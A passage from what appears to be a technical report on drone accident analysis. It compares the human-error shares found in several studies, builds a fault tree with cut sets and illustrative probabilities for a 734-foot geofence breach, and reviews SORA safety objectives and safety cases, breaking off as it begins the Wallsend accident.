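The pilots had a median of 38 hours of flying experience, and 10.5 hours on the type of drone that crashed. In 62% of the accidents, the pilot had less than 20 hours on the type. El Safany and Bromfield suggest that regulators should require a minimum amount of experience. Inexperience may well increase the risk, but establishing this would require knowing what share of all flights the less experienced pilots make. If they also made 62% of flights, their accident rate per flight would be the same as other pilots'.

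Çoban (2025), in *Examination of Human Factors in Civilian Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Accidents*, studied 85 accidents in the United Kingdom between 2015 and 2025 and found a much higher human share, 35%. Çoban sorted the causes into four classes and added two of them, actions (22%) and people (13%), to get this figure. The other two were resources (39%), which mostly meant technical problems, and environment (26%).

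The two British studies overlap by more than six years, so they probably share many accidents. The gap between 6% and 35% is therefore more likely to come from differences in how the studies coded accidents than from any change in how well people fly. Çoban's four percentages add up to 100, so they divide a single total and do not show how many accidents had at least one human factor. Çoban also chose the accidents purposively and stopped at saturation, the point where further cases add nothing new. This is normal in qualitative research, but it does not produce a representative sample.

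An earlier analysis of civil drones covered 152 accidents and incidents from 2006 to 2015. The researchers took cases from databases such as NASA's voluntary reporting system and assigned each one a main type of contributing factor. Equipment problems were the main factor in 41% of cases and human factors in 15%, while the factor was unknown in 35%. Excluding the unknown cases, the shares were 64% for equipment and 23% for human factors.

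Leaving out the unknown cases assumes that they resemble the rest, but they may not, because a broken motor is easier to find in the wreckage than evidence of inattention. The human share would range from 15% if human factors caused none of the unknown cases to 50% if they caused all of them. The sample also included aircraft that were not small. In one case, one of the aircraft's four satellite modems failed, and few hobby drones carry satellite modems.

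### Fifty-one errors after Hurricane Ian

Accident records cannot show how often people make mistakes on flights that end safely. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres (2024) studied missions instead. After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, squads from fire and rescue services, law enforcement, a university and an insurer flew small drones for the state's drone task force. All the pilots were experienced. The squads filmed damaged infrastructure or took photographs that specialists combined into maps. A mission counted as successful only if usable data reached the incident commanders on time.

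Murphy and Manzini managed the data and kept the mission logs for the first four days of flying, from 29 September to 2 October. The logs recorded 51 human errors across 34 missions. Three missions had no human errors. Of the other 31, four failed and 27 produced late or degraded data. No human error directly caused an aircraft to fail.

Murphy and colleagues classed 35 of the errors as procedural and 16 as skill-based errors, in which the squad configured or controlled the drone wrongly. The most common procedural error, on 27 missions, was handing in files with the wrong names. Each file took little time to correct, but most squads returned in the late afternoon, and the backlog delayed data that the commanders needed for their evening planning. The most common skill-based error, on ten missions, was failing to set the drone to save a record of its flight path.

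In three of the four failed missions, a software bug moved the camera to the wrong angle after take-off. The drones followed the correct path and took pictures at the correct intervals, but the pictures were unusable for mapping. The pilots did not notice the problem, although it was visible in the live view on their screens. In the fourth failed mission, the squad forgot to start recording and then did not notice the missing data in the check after landing.

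Murphy and colleagues counted the camera failures as human errors because the pilots could have noticed the fault and flown again with other software. El Safany and Bromfield's rule classifies a failure by its first event, which was the bug in three of the four cases, so those three would count as technical. A hazard analysis should record both the software and human factors, since either better software or a better check of the camera view would have saved the mission.

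Thirteen of the errors occurred during preparation, three in flight and 35 after landing. The data managers saw only what the squads brought back and did not observe the flights, and tired pilots did not want to answer questions. Murphy and colleagues therefore treat their count as a minimum and warn that there may have been many more errors in flight.

A lack of training alone does not explain the procedural errors. Every squad had taken part in an exercise or a deployment within the past year, and each mission came with a slip of paper showing the required format. The squads may have gone back to the habits of their own agencies. Fatigue is another possible cause, because the error rate per mission more than doubled, from 6 errors on 11 missions in the first two days to 29 on 23 missions in the last two. But the squads also moved from filming to mapping over that time, which could also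 have raised the rate.

Almost none of these errors would appear in accident records. A misnamed file causes no damage or injury, so investigators have no reason to open a case. The same is true of the failed missions, although each lost a day of information about an area that mattered to the commanders. Accident records can therefore make operators look far more reliable in their job as a whole than they are.

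The 91% of missions that contained an error still can't be compared with the 6% of British accidents that began with one, because the first figure is a share of missions, not accidents, and most of the errors could not have hurt anyone. But if ordinary missions usually contain a mistake, an investigator who looks for one after a crash will probably find one, whether or not it made a difference. Asking whether the accident would have happened without that mistake guards against wrongly blaming it.

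### No reliable figure for sensors

The technical classes in these studies include propellers, motors, batteries and radio links as well as sensors, so the large technical share is not evidence that sensors fail often. El Safany and Bromfield, Williams, Koch and the civil analysis of 152 cases all count technical failures without giving sensors a separate class.

El Safany and Bromfield's categories do not count sensor failures separately. A defective barometer could go under manufacturing (34% of accidents) and a false GPS position under automation (14%). Magnetic interference, which usually affects a drone through its compass, comes under communications (8%). Sensor failures could account for anything from none of the accidents to about 56%, a range too wide to be useful. Much of the manufacturing share has nothing to do with sensors, since propellers came off often enough for the British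 regulator to issue requirements to prevent it.

American incident reports have the same limitation. *An Examination of UAS Incidents*, a 2025 study of flights under the US rules for commercial drones, puts sensor malfunctions in a class called "equipment issues", along with other broken components, software failures, lost radio links and frequency interference. The forum counts of compass and GPS trouble list the sensors separately, but they cover pilots' questions, not accidents.

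A new sensor category would help, but some accidents would still be hard to classify. In November 2000, the US Navy lost a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that weighed over a tonne. According to Williams, someone had damaged its antennas while handling it on the ground. As a result, the radar altimeter read 2 feet when the helicopter was hovering at 500 feet. When the crew commanded it to land, it descended 2 feet, and the control system registered a landing and shut down the engine. In 2024, Amazon's drones at Pendleton fell for much the same reason.

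The Fire Scout crash began with a human error, followed by a sensor failure and software that relied on a single reading, so it belongs in counts of both human errors and sensor failures. To calculate the share of accidents that involve sensor failures, investigators would need to record which sensor gave a wrong reading, what the reading was and why it was wrong, separately from the cause they assign to the accident.

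### Why the shares differ

The published human shares are percentages of different things:

| Source | Aircraft | Human share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Safany and Bromfield | Mostly under 10 kg | 6% | Accidents that began with an operator error |
| Calculated from the same study | Mostly under 10 kg | 17% to 23% | Accidents with any recorded operator error |
| Civil analysis, 2006 to 2015 | Mixed | 15% or 23% | Cases with or without the unknowns |
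| Çoban | British civil drones | 35% | Four classes that add up to 100% |
| Williams | 150 kg and above | 21% to 67% | Accidents with any human factor, by type |
| Grindley and colleagues | Medium or large | 55% | Mishaps with any human factor |
| Air Force study in Adams | Military | 60% | Accidents with any human factor |
| Murphy and colleagues | Small | 91% | Missions with any human error |

The rule for recording causes can matter a lot, as an example with ten invented accidents shows. One analyst records only the first event in each accident, and another records everything that contributed.

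| | Accident | First event | All contributing factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A defective propeller comes off | Other technical | Other technical |
| 2 | The battery weakens and the pilot ignores the warning | Other technical | Other technical, operator |
| 3 | The compass gives a false heading and the pilot takes over too late | Sensor | Sensor, operator |
| 4 | The GPS position jumps and the drone hits a tree at once | Sensor | Sensor |
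| 5 | The radio link drops and the drone flies home into a crane, at a height the pilot set too low | Other technical | Other technical, operator |
| 6 | The pilot types a wrong coordinate and the drone hits a mast | Operator | Operator |
| 7 | A motor stops close to the ground | Other technical | Other technical |
| 8 | A gust moves the drone and the pilot steers the wrong way | Environment | Environment, operator |
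| 9 | The lidar falsely indicates a landing and the motors stop | Sensor | Sensor |
| 10 | A motor loses power and the pilot selects the wrong flight mode | Other technical | Other technical, operator |

Under the first-event rule, operators caused one accident in ten. When the analyst records every factor, operators contributed to six in ten. Another analyst might divide the 6 operator factors by all 15 factors and report 40%. All three figures would be correct for the same accidents, but a reader who saw only the percentages would think the analysts disagreed.

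The sensor share is 30% under both of the first two rules because in these examples the sensor always fails before the operator errs. El Safany and Bromfield found that operator error was more common as a contributory factor than as a cause, a pattern these invented cases exaggerate. People often have to respond to a failure that has already begun, so a rule that counts only the first event will miss many of their errors. Analysts must also judge which event counts as the first. In accident 5, the pilot chose the return height before the link dropped. An analyst who counts that choice as the first event will raise the operators' share under the first-event rule from 10% to 20%.

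An accident can be coded only if someone reports it. The Air Force study that Adams describes counted only mishaps that caused more than $20,000 in damage. Even the US Army's lowest class started at $2,000. Many small drones cost less than $2,000, so one could be destroyed in a crash without reaching either threshold.

Hobby flights are also largely missing from the records. Private flights made up only 3% of El Safany and Bromfield's accidents, although private drones make up a much larger share of all drones, and the researchers think many private accidents went unreported. If accidents 2, 6 and 8 in the invented list were unreported hobby flights, the operators' share would fall from 10% to zero under the first-event rule, and from 60% to 43% with all factors recorded. The real bias could go either way, because hobby pilots may make more mistakes than professionals but may also fly cheaper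 drones that break more often.

Voluntary reporting can raise the share of incidents attributed to human causes. *An Examination of UAS Incidents* describes an operator who flew without the required airspace authorization to avoid a long return trip, and another who exceeded a height limit while searching for a suspect. Nothing on either drone had failed, and the incidents were reportable only because a person had broken a rule. A collection with many such cases will contain a lot of human error but provide little evidence of how often sensors fail.

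None of these shares is an accident rate, which requires the number of hours flown. The Army's figures for the Shadow show why this matters. According to Koch, the fleet flew 77,286 hours in fiscal 2017 and about 30,700 in fiscal 2021, while its rate of mishaps nearly doubled. Taking the increase as a full doubling, the number of mishaps changed by a factor of

2 × 30,700 / 77,286 = 0.79

The count would have fallen by about a fifth even as the danger per hour of flying doubled. Someone who saw only the count would have thought safety was improving.

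Flight hours also help to explain a change in the human share of mishaps. The Shadow's share rose from 17% to 40%, which could mean that crews made more errors or that the equipment broke less. If the overall mishap rate per flight hour doubled between the two periods, the rate of human-error mishaps rose by a factor of about 4.7 (2 × 0.40 / 0.17), and the rate of all other mishaps rose by a factor of about 1.4 (2 × 0.60 / 0.83). These figures are rough because Koch gives the rates and the shares for slightly different periods and classes of mishap, but they suggest that both rates rose and that the human-error rate rose much faster.

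El Safany and Bromfield had no data on flight hours, so they could not calculate accident rates. They recorded 24 accidents in 2019 and 8 in the part of 2021 they covered, but the pandemic had reduced flying, so the drop is not evidence that drones became safer. A company can avoid this problem by logging every mission, including the uneventful ones, and recording each operator error and sensor fault separately. It can then calculate how often each occurs per mission or per hour. Those rates will fit its own drones and crews better than any share of accidents reported in the published studies.

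## Building a hazard tree that includes the operator

Flight logs can show a company how often its pilots forget a setting and how often its compasses fail, but not which combinations of errors and faults would put a drone out of control, or how likely each combination is. Engineers usually work this out with failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from the parts, or fault tree analysis, which starts from the accident. Both methods can include the operator, but analysts often leave people out or give them a single entry marked "pilot error".

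### Starting from the parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists every part of the aircraft, the ways each part can fail (its failure modes), and what each failure would do to the flight. A version called FMECA adds a ranking by criticality. One common ranking scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores. Some rows for a small drone might look like this, with invented scores:

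| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller | Comes off | Drone falls | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| GPS receiver | Jumps to a false position | Drone flies off to correct an error that does not exist | 6 | 4 | 5 | 120 |
| Barometer | Drifts | Drone holds the wrong height | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |

The product can be misleading because a rare fault that could kill someone (10 × 2 × 2) scores the same as a frequent nuisance (2 × 4 × 5).

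The operator is missing from this table because the table lists only parts. An analyst can add a row for "throttle stick at the bottom", but the effect depends on the flight mode, so the table would need a row for each mode and more rows for each possible cause of a mode change. Analysts using FMEA also consider failures one at a time, so they can easily miss an accident that requires a setting, a stick position and a mode change together.

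Some published analyses cover human causes only briefly. *Qualitative and Quantitative Risk Analysis and Safety Assessment of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2019) lists autopilot errors, bugs in code, vision system failures and several other problems in the software row of its table of hazard sources. The "human factor" row contains only a lack of safety culture and security attacks. Attackers are not operators, so the vague phrase about safety culture has to cover everything the crew might do wrong. The table lists an "erroneous waypoint" under the navigational environment, although a person may well have typed it.

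FMECA can cover human error if the analyst lists human actions as carefully as components. *HIFuzz*, from the University of Notre Dame, used FMECA to assess flight tests in which people deliberately made mistakes.

### Starting from the unwanted event

A fault tree runs in the other direction. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top, writes beneath it the events that could cause it, and carries on downwards until each branch ends in a basic event that needs no further explanation. Gates join the levels. An AND gate means that all the events beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, their probabilities combine as follows:

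AND: p₁ × p₂

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

When both probabilities are small, the OR result is close to p₁ + p₂.

A fault tree can represent a combination of a person, a mode and a stick position, which FMEA handles badly. But the analyst decides where to end each branch, and often ends the human branch early. Altiscope's *Using Fault Trees to Compute UAV Mission Risk* describes two trees for loss of control and collision, used to find the most likely contributing factors. It lists operator error as one factor, along with weather, navigation reliability and battery performance. A company can learn from this that operators matter, but not whether to change the checklist, the screen or the take-off procedure.

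Other trees leave out the operator. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) presents a tree whose top event is a mid-air collision in a swarm that searches for missing people. In this tree, two drones collide only if they are on a collision course and both layers of collision avoidance fail, the shared flight planning and each drone's own sensors. The tree has no event for a commander who enters the wrong search area or a pilot who takes over at a bad moment. The omission is understandable in a study of onboard architecture, but a company that copied the tree into its own analysis would also leave out operator errors.

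Adding a single "pilot error" box to a hazard tree can be worse than leaving the pilot out. If an analyst joins "pilot error" and "sensor failure" with an OR gate under "loss of control", either event alone always causes loss of control in the tree. This leaves out cases where a pilot notices a sensor failure and saves the drone, or where a pilot's slip does no harm because the autopilot is flying.

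### From system hazards to human interaction points

In *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*, Vierhauser, Al Islam and colleagues (2021) set out to fill in the human branch of the hazard tree systematically. They focused on people on the loop, an arrangement that moves errors to the boundary between person and machine. They built trees for small drones in general, which a project could adapt to its own missions. They also made their research materials public.

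The method starts from hazards that the researchers found through a literature search, and it adds detail in stages. The example of a drone that loses its radio link and flies home into a crane shows what each stage contributes:

1. The analyst states the system hazard, which here is a drone flying lower than the obstacles around it.
2. The analyst finds the human interaction points. Someone chose the return height before take-off, and someone could still intervene when the drone turned for home.
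3. The analyst notes the mission mode in which each point matters. The return height has no effect during the search itself and becomes critical once the drone starts its automatic return.
4. The analyst lists the hazard factors, the conditions that make the hazard more likely or harder to stop. The height may be left over from a flatter site, or the screen may not display it.
5. The analyst attaches a mitigation to each factor, such as a pre-flight screen that shows the return height beside the tallest known obstacle.

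An entry such as "pilot set the return height too low" would have stopped at the second stage and left out the later stages, which include things the designer can change.

To evaluate the trees, Vierhauser and colleagues first checked how well the trees covered recent drone incidents from media reports and regulators' records. They then asked six domain experts to use the trees to identify and document hazards in usage scenarios. They concluded that the hazards effectively covered a wide variety of applications and that the trees were useful for stimulating "safety-thinking".

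The coverage result depends on how specific the branches are. A tree with one branch called "pilot error" would cover every pilot-caused incident but be useless. The tree can also match every reported incident and still miss a hazard that has not yet caused one.

Six experts are enough to show that people can work with the trees, but such a small group could miss problems that would appear among more users. If one analyst in five misread a certain branch, there would be a 26% chance (0.8⁶) that none of the six did. Experts also bring their own knowledge, so a hobby pilot or a small company might get less out of the same tree.

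### The flight that reached 734 feet

In spring 2023, the Notre Dame team was testing one of its own autonomous drones on a planned route while the remote pilot in command supervised. The south-west corner of the route ran into the geofence, and nobody had set what the drone should do if it crossed the fence. Chambers and colleagues report in *HIFuzz* that the drone crossed it, changed to Stabilized mode, flew north and climbed to 734 feet (224 metres) above the ground, exceeding the legal limit of 400 feet (122 metres).

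The flight log showed that the pilot had left the throttle stick slightly above neutral. This had no effect while the autopilot was flying, but in Stabilized mode it produced slightly more thrust than the drone needed to hover. After the breach, the pilot lost track of the flight path and did not act in time. The team suspected that wind also contributed. The published account does not explain why the drone changed mode even though the fence had no action to trigger.

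A drone can climb a long way with only slightly more thrust than it needs to hover. If thrust exceeds the drone's weight by 5%, the drone accelerates upwards at about 0.49 m/s² and, without air resistance, gains 100 metres in √(2 × 100 / 0.49), or about 20 seconds. The true excess may have been different, but a climb like this gives a pilot several times as long to react as the 3.7-second fall at Pendleton, so the hazard tree needs a separate entry for the late response.

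Chambers and colleagues call it "very shortsighted" to blame the operator, and their throttle procedure shows why. By default, PX4 required the throttle stick to be fully down before the motors could start, but a pilot who might have to take over needed it at neutral. The team had therefore told pilots to move the stick during take-off, when they were busiest. In field tests, pilots almost always remembered to move it but often left it slightly off neutral, which they attributed to the stress and workload of supervising several drones.

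Following the steps of the 2021 method, an analyst could record the flight like this:

| Human interaction point | When it matters | Hazard factor | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the route and the fence | Planning | A corner of the route meets the fence | Software rejects a route that crosses the fence |
| Choosing the fence action | Set-up | The system accepts "none" | Software applies one standard action to every drone |
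| Moving the throttle to neutral | Take-off | The pilot is watching several drones | Motors can start with the stick at neutral |
| Following the flight path | After the breach | The mode change is easy to miss | A clear alert names the new mode |
| Taking over | After the breach | The pilot has to work out what to do | Crews rehearse the response |

The team redesigned the take-off so that the throttle could stay at neutral from the start, added alerts for a stick that was out of place, and automated the failsafe settings. Reminding the pilots would have been easier, but Chambers and colleagues judged that it would not be enough, since the pilots already knew what to do.

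### Adding a sensor branch and finding the cut sets

The top event in the tree for this flight is the drone climbing out of control above the legal limit. This happens only if the drone starts to climb when it should not and nobody stops it in time.

The 2023 climb began with a combination of settings and a mode change, but a sensor failure could also cause one. If the height estimate is far too low, the autopilot will climb to correct an error that does not exist. That August, the same team had an altitude error in the opposite direction from the one in the tree. The wrong reading sent a drone home to a waypoint alarmingly close to the ground, and the pilot had to take control.

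Written out, the tree looks like this:

- The drone climbs out of control above the limit (AND)
  - The drone starts to climb (OR)
    - Operator branch (AND)
      - R: the route crosses the fence
      - G: the fence has no action
      - M: the drone changes to Stabilized mode
      - T: the throttle is above neutral
    - Sensor branch
      - H: the height estimate is far too low
  - Nobody stops the climb in time (OR)
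    - P: the pilot loses track of the flight path
    - L: the pilot is slow to act for some other reason

The label "operator branch" is convenient but imprecise, because M may have had a technical cause. Both P and L may have applied in 2023, which the OR gate allows.

To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst writes the tree as an expression, with a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR, and multiplies it out:

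(R·G·M·T + H) · (P + L) = R·G·M·T·P + R·G·M·T·L + H·P + H·L

Each of the four terms is a minimal cut set. If every event in a term occurs, the drone climbs out of control. Preventing any one of those events stops that combination from causing the climb.

Even without numbers, these terms show that the design has no single point of failure for this hazard. The operator combinations need five events and the sensor combinations only two, so the sensor branch deserves attention even if height errors are rare. A reliable fence action would eliminate both operator combinations but not the sensor ones. A height limit in the fence would not stop the sensor-driven climb either, because the autopilot would compare the limit with the same false height estimate.

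P or L appears in every term. A climb that starts with a bad sensor becomes an accident only if the pilot also fails to stop it, so half of the combinations involve both a human and a sensor failure and can't be attributed to just one.

### What better sensors would change

The probabilities below are invented. They illustrate the calculation and are not estimates for any real drone.

| Event | Illustrative probability per flight |
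|---|---|
| R: route crosses the fence | 0.05 |
| G: fence has no action | 0.1 |
| M: drone changes to Stabilized mode after crossing | 0.2 |
| T: throttle above neutral | 0.2 |
| H: height estimate far too low | 0.00001 |
| P: pilot loses track of the flight path | 0.25 |
| L: pilot is slow to act for another reason | 0.2 |

The operator branch has a probability of 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.0002. The chance that nobody stops the climb is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.4. Adding the sensor branch gives the total:

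(0.0002 + 0.00001) × 0.4 = 0.000084

That is 8.4 uncontrolled climbs in 100,000 flights. Adding the four cut sets would give 9.45, which is too high because the sum counts flights with both P and L twice. Adding works well only when the events are rare, and human errors often aren't.

If the company buys height sensors that are ten times more reliable, H falls to 0.000001, but the total drops only from 8.4 to 8.04 climbs, or about 4%.

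In the reverse case, the company has already automated its fence settings, so G is only 0.005, but its drones vibrate badly and H is 0.0002. The total is again 8.4, and this time the better sensors reduce it to 1.2.

| Uncontrolled climbs per 100,000 flights | From the operator branch | From the sensor branch | Total | Total with better sensors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator branch dominates | 8.0 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 8.04 | 4% |
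| Sensor branch dominates | 0.4 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 86% |

If s is the sensor branch's share of the total and the sensors become k times more reliable, the total falls by the fraction

s × (1 − 1/k)

Even perfect sensors cannot reduce the total by more than s, the sensor branch's share. The same formula applies to training or checklists, with the operator branch's share in place of s. A company that doesn't know which branch dominates can't tell whether to spend its money on sensors or procedures.

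It could instead improve the pilot's response, because the chance of a missed recovery, P, multiplies both branches. If better alerts cut P from 0.4 to 0.2, the total halves in both cases. This calculation is slightly optimistic because it assumes that a climb is equally easy to notice whatever its cause. When the height estimate is wrong, the pilot's screen also shows the wrong height, so a pilot who trusts it will think the drone is where it should be. P should therefore be higher in the sensor branch than in the operator branch.

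### When one cause produces several errors

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the events are independent, and human errors in the same flight rarely are. A rushed pilot is more likely to skip the fence action, put the throttle in the wrong position and then lose track of the drone. A screen that hides the mode change makes it harder to follow the flight and to respond in time.

The effect can be large even when the average error rates stay the same. Suppose that one flight in ten is rushed and that errors are concentrated in those flights:

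| | Calm flights (90%) | Rushed flights (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence has no action | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Throttle above neutral | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Nobody stops the climb | 35% | 85% | 40% |
| All three together | 0.26% | 30.4% | 3.3% |

Multiplying the same single-event averages as before gives 0.8% for all three events together, but the true figure is 3.3%, about four times as much. The operator branch then produces about 33 uncontrolled climbs in 100,000 flights instead of 8. Rushed flights account for about 93% of these climbs, so a rule against launching in a hurry could prevent more of them than improving any single step.

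An analyst can account for a shared cause, such as rushing, by evaluating the tree once for calm flights and once for rushed ones, then taking a weighted average of the results. Without data on rushed flights, the analyst can at least mark which events share a cause and avoid multiplying their probabilities as if the events were independent.

Technical redundancy has the same weakness. Giacomossi and colleagues assume that each of a drone's two navigation channels fails about once in 10,000 hours. They multiply the two rates to get a simultaneous failure about once in 100 million hours, which is better than their target of once in 10 million. But if just 1% of one channel's failures also disabled the other, for example through a shared software bug or source of interference, both would fail about once in a million hours, ten times more often than the target allows. Their architecture has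 further protections, including a forced landing when one channel fails, but there would be no time for that landing if a bug disabled both channels at once.

### Probabilities that few people have measured

The obvious objection to putting numbers on such a tree is that nobody knows most of them. A human error probability is simple to define:

human error probability = number of errors / number of opportunities for the error

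Drone operators rarely count errors or the opportunities for them. Murphy and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that only 5 discussed specific sources of pilot error. Their Hurricane Ian data allow a rough estimate for one error. On 10 of 34 missions, the squad failed to set the drone to save its flight path. If each mission offered one opportunity for this error, its probability is 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 46%. This estimate describes tired squads in a disaster area and a single setting, so it would be a poor guide to how often a research team leaves a fence action unset.

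Other industries estimate these probabilities with methods called human reliability analysis. According to *Human Factors Hazard Model*, these methods are often complicated, slow, expensive and specific to applications such as nuclear power. The paper proposes a method based on fault trees and event trees (diagrams that trace an initial event to its possible outcomes) for work that depends on physical skill, such as operating vehicles or remote machines. Flying a drone by hand fits that description better than running a reactor, but the method still needs error rates from someone who has observed the task.

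Plioutsias (2017) criticized published risk analyses of drones for taking data from civil aviation and for relying on probabilities without an inclusive list of hazards. Plioutsias also compared 19 drones and found large differences in how fully they met the same safety requirements. A failure rate from one model may therefore be wrong for another, and an operator error rate measured with one control screen may be wrong for a different screen.

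Collecting new data takes a long time when the errors are rare. To be 95% confident that an error occurs in fewer than 1 flight in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 flights without that error. A small company may never fly that many with the same software and procedures.

Much of a hazard tree's value doesn't depend on numbers. The cut sets for the 734-foot flight, the shared role of the pilot's response and the list of mitigations all came from the tree's structure. The 2021 hazard trees also rely on people's knowledge of drones to identify hazards and ways to reduce them, which doesn't require error rates.

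Rough ranges can also help. In the first case above, suppose the chance of a misplaced throttle is between 0.05 and 0.5. Sensors that are ten times better then reduce the total by 15% at the low end of that range and 2% at the high end, so the advice to look at procedures first holds throughout. But the advice would change if all four probabilities in the operator branch were five times too high, which is also plausible. The branch would then shrink by a factor of 5⁴, or 625, and the better sensors would reduce the total by 87%.

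The objection is therefore right about single figures such as "8.4 per 100,000", which look far more precise than they are, but it is much weaker against the tree itself. An analyst who has no data should publish the tree, test its conclusion over wide ranges of values and say which values could reverse it.

### How SORA treats human error

Regulators face the same lack of data when they decide whether to allow a risky operation. The European Union's "specific" category covers operations too risky for the everyday rules but not risky enough to need full aircraft certification. Companies that want to fly in this category usually apply the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The current version, 2.5, is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

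SORA has ten steps. The company describes the operation, works out the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and accounts for any measures that reduce either risk. The two resulting risks determine a level from I to VI, called the SAIL. The higher the level, the less often the company may lose control of the operation and the more evidence it must provide.

For people on the ground, the target is fewer than one death per million flight hours. The link to a fault tree is a simple multiplication:

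deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × chance that a loss of control kills someone

If one loss of control in 1,000 would kill somebody, the company may have no more than one loss of control per 1,000 hours. With 20-minute flights, the illustrative tree's 8.4 climbs per 100,000 flights amount to about 0.25 per 1,000 hours. The version with rushed crews gives almost exactly 1 per 1,000 hours, so this hazard alone would reach the limit.

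Applicants must meet up to 17 operational safety objectives, but they do not have to calculate a human error probability. The objectives cover human error and the human–machine interface as well as design, maintenance, training and bad weather. Each objective has low, medium and high levels of robustness, and at the lower SAILs applicants may not have to demonstrate some objectives.

In the United Kingdom's version of SORA, one of these objectives, the Civil Aviation Authority's *OSO 19*, covers safe recovery from human error. It concerns equipment that detects errors or helps the crew recover from them, such as functional tests, safety pins, controls that require an acknowledgement, and energy monitoring. Its examples of errors include loading a payload badly, so that it falls off in flight, and not extending an antenna mast properly.

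The objective sets no requirements for SAIL 1 and 2, and above that the requirements grow with the risk. At SAIL 3, the company declares that it developed these systems to industry best practice and provides evidence, which the authority may or may not examine. At SAIL 4 and 5, the systems must meet a standard that the authority accepts, and the authority assesses the evidence. At SAIL 6, the authority also checks through continuing oversight that the company still complies.

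Other objectives cover other parts of the human branch. The UK CAA's *OSO 20* requires a company at SAIL 4 or 5 to use demonstrations or simulations to evaluate whether the control interface suits the mission. The CAA's *OSO 16* covers crew coordination through procedures and training and, from SAIL 3, communication devices. Separate objectives cover operational procedures, training and protection against commands that would take the drone outside its safe flight limits.

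These objectives would cover most of the tree for the 734-foot flight. An automatic test could catch the missing fence action, an interface evaluation could reveal that pilots overlook the mode change, and training could speed up the response. But SORA does not require an analyst to show how the errors combine, so a company could meet each objective separately without noticing that the same rushed take-off undermines several of them. EASA does recommend that companies flying several drones together, as in light shows, look for failures that affect many drones at once. One such failure occurred at the Orlando show, where a misplaced centre point sent several drones across each other's paths.

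SORA also largely leaves member states and individual companies to decide what makes an operator fit to fly. DRONELIFE (2026), a trade publication, describes it as a risk assessment tool and "not a prescriptive human performance standard". In the UK, the regulator promotes a checklist called IMSAFE, which pilots use to assess their own illness, medication, stress, alcohol, fatigue, and eating and hydration. Stress and fatigue are shared causes of failure that can invalidate a fault tree's probability calculations, but the checklist relies on tired or stressed pilots to judge themselves accurately.

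### Recording the result in a safety case

SORA ends with a portfolio of documents showing how the operation meets each requirement. A safety case has a similar purpose but also sets out the reasoning, as a structured argument that an operation is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (Clothier, Denney and Pai, 2022) combines such arguments with barrier models, which set out the safety measures between a hazard and the harm it could do.

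Goal Structuring Notation is a common format. The top goal is the company's claim, and context boxes list the conditions under which it holds. Strategies break the top goal into smaller goals, each supported by evidence. The Notre Dame team used this notation for two of its planned field tests.

A safety case can reduce the operator to a single box, just as a fault tree can. In *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces*, Hunter, Gohar and colleagues (2025) designed a system that would generate a safety case for each request to fly a drone into controlled airspace. Their model of flights, pilots, vehicles and weather has 51 features and allows 288,202 combinations, far too many to write the cases by hand. In their example, the argument about the pilot rests on a certificate and enough flight hours. A pilot who lacks them can still qualify through a second argument about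 the weather and the drone's limits.

Hunter and colleagues reason that a certified pilot with a good record can be trusted to make the detailed checks. This is a sensible quick test for entry, and they suggest that a measure of competence could later supplement flight hours. However, a certificate and flight hours are weak evidence that a pilot will avoid errors like those in the 734-foot flight. They show that the pilot once knew the rules and has practiced, but not that today's fence has an action set or that the throttle is at neutral.

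A safety case based on the hazard tree would have a goal for each event the company relies on preventing. For the fence, the goal might be that no drone takes off without a breach action set. The context would name the software version and the type of mission, the strategy would be to block take-off automatically, and the evidence would be test results that include attempts to start the motors with the setting missing. The goal for the pilot's response would need different evidence, such as timed exercises in which a drone changes mode without warning while the pilot supervises several others. Exercises with a rested pilot and a single drone would support a much narrower claim.

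The company should also record its assumptions, including which events it treated as independent and which probabilities it guessed. If a later flight log shows a drone in the air with no fence action, the evidence for that goal has failed, and the company has to fix the block on take-off and retest it before relying on the claim.

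## Analysing the operator as part of the control system

A fault tree can represent a combination of a setting, a flight mode and a late response, but only if the analyst has already thought of it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a way to search for such combinations. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it. The analyst works out who or what gives commands, what information those commands are based on, and when a normally safe command would be dangerous.

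This approach can find accidents in which nothing breaks. One of Leveson and Thomas's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements did not include them. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, much as Amazon's drones later cut their motors at Pendleton. An accident on a British building site shows how the approach works when one of the controllers is a person.

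### A survey flight at Wallsend

On 13 December 2019, two trained pilots were surveying a construction site at Wallsend in north-east England using a DJI M600 Pro, a six-rotor drone that weighed 12.8 kg with its camera. One pilot held the transmitter and the other observed. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated the flight and published the official report, *DJI M600 Pro* (2020).

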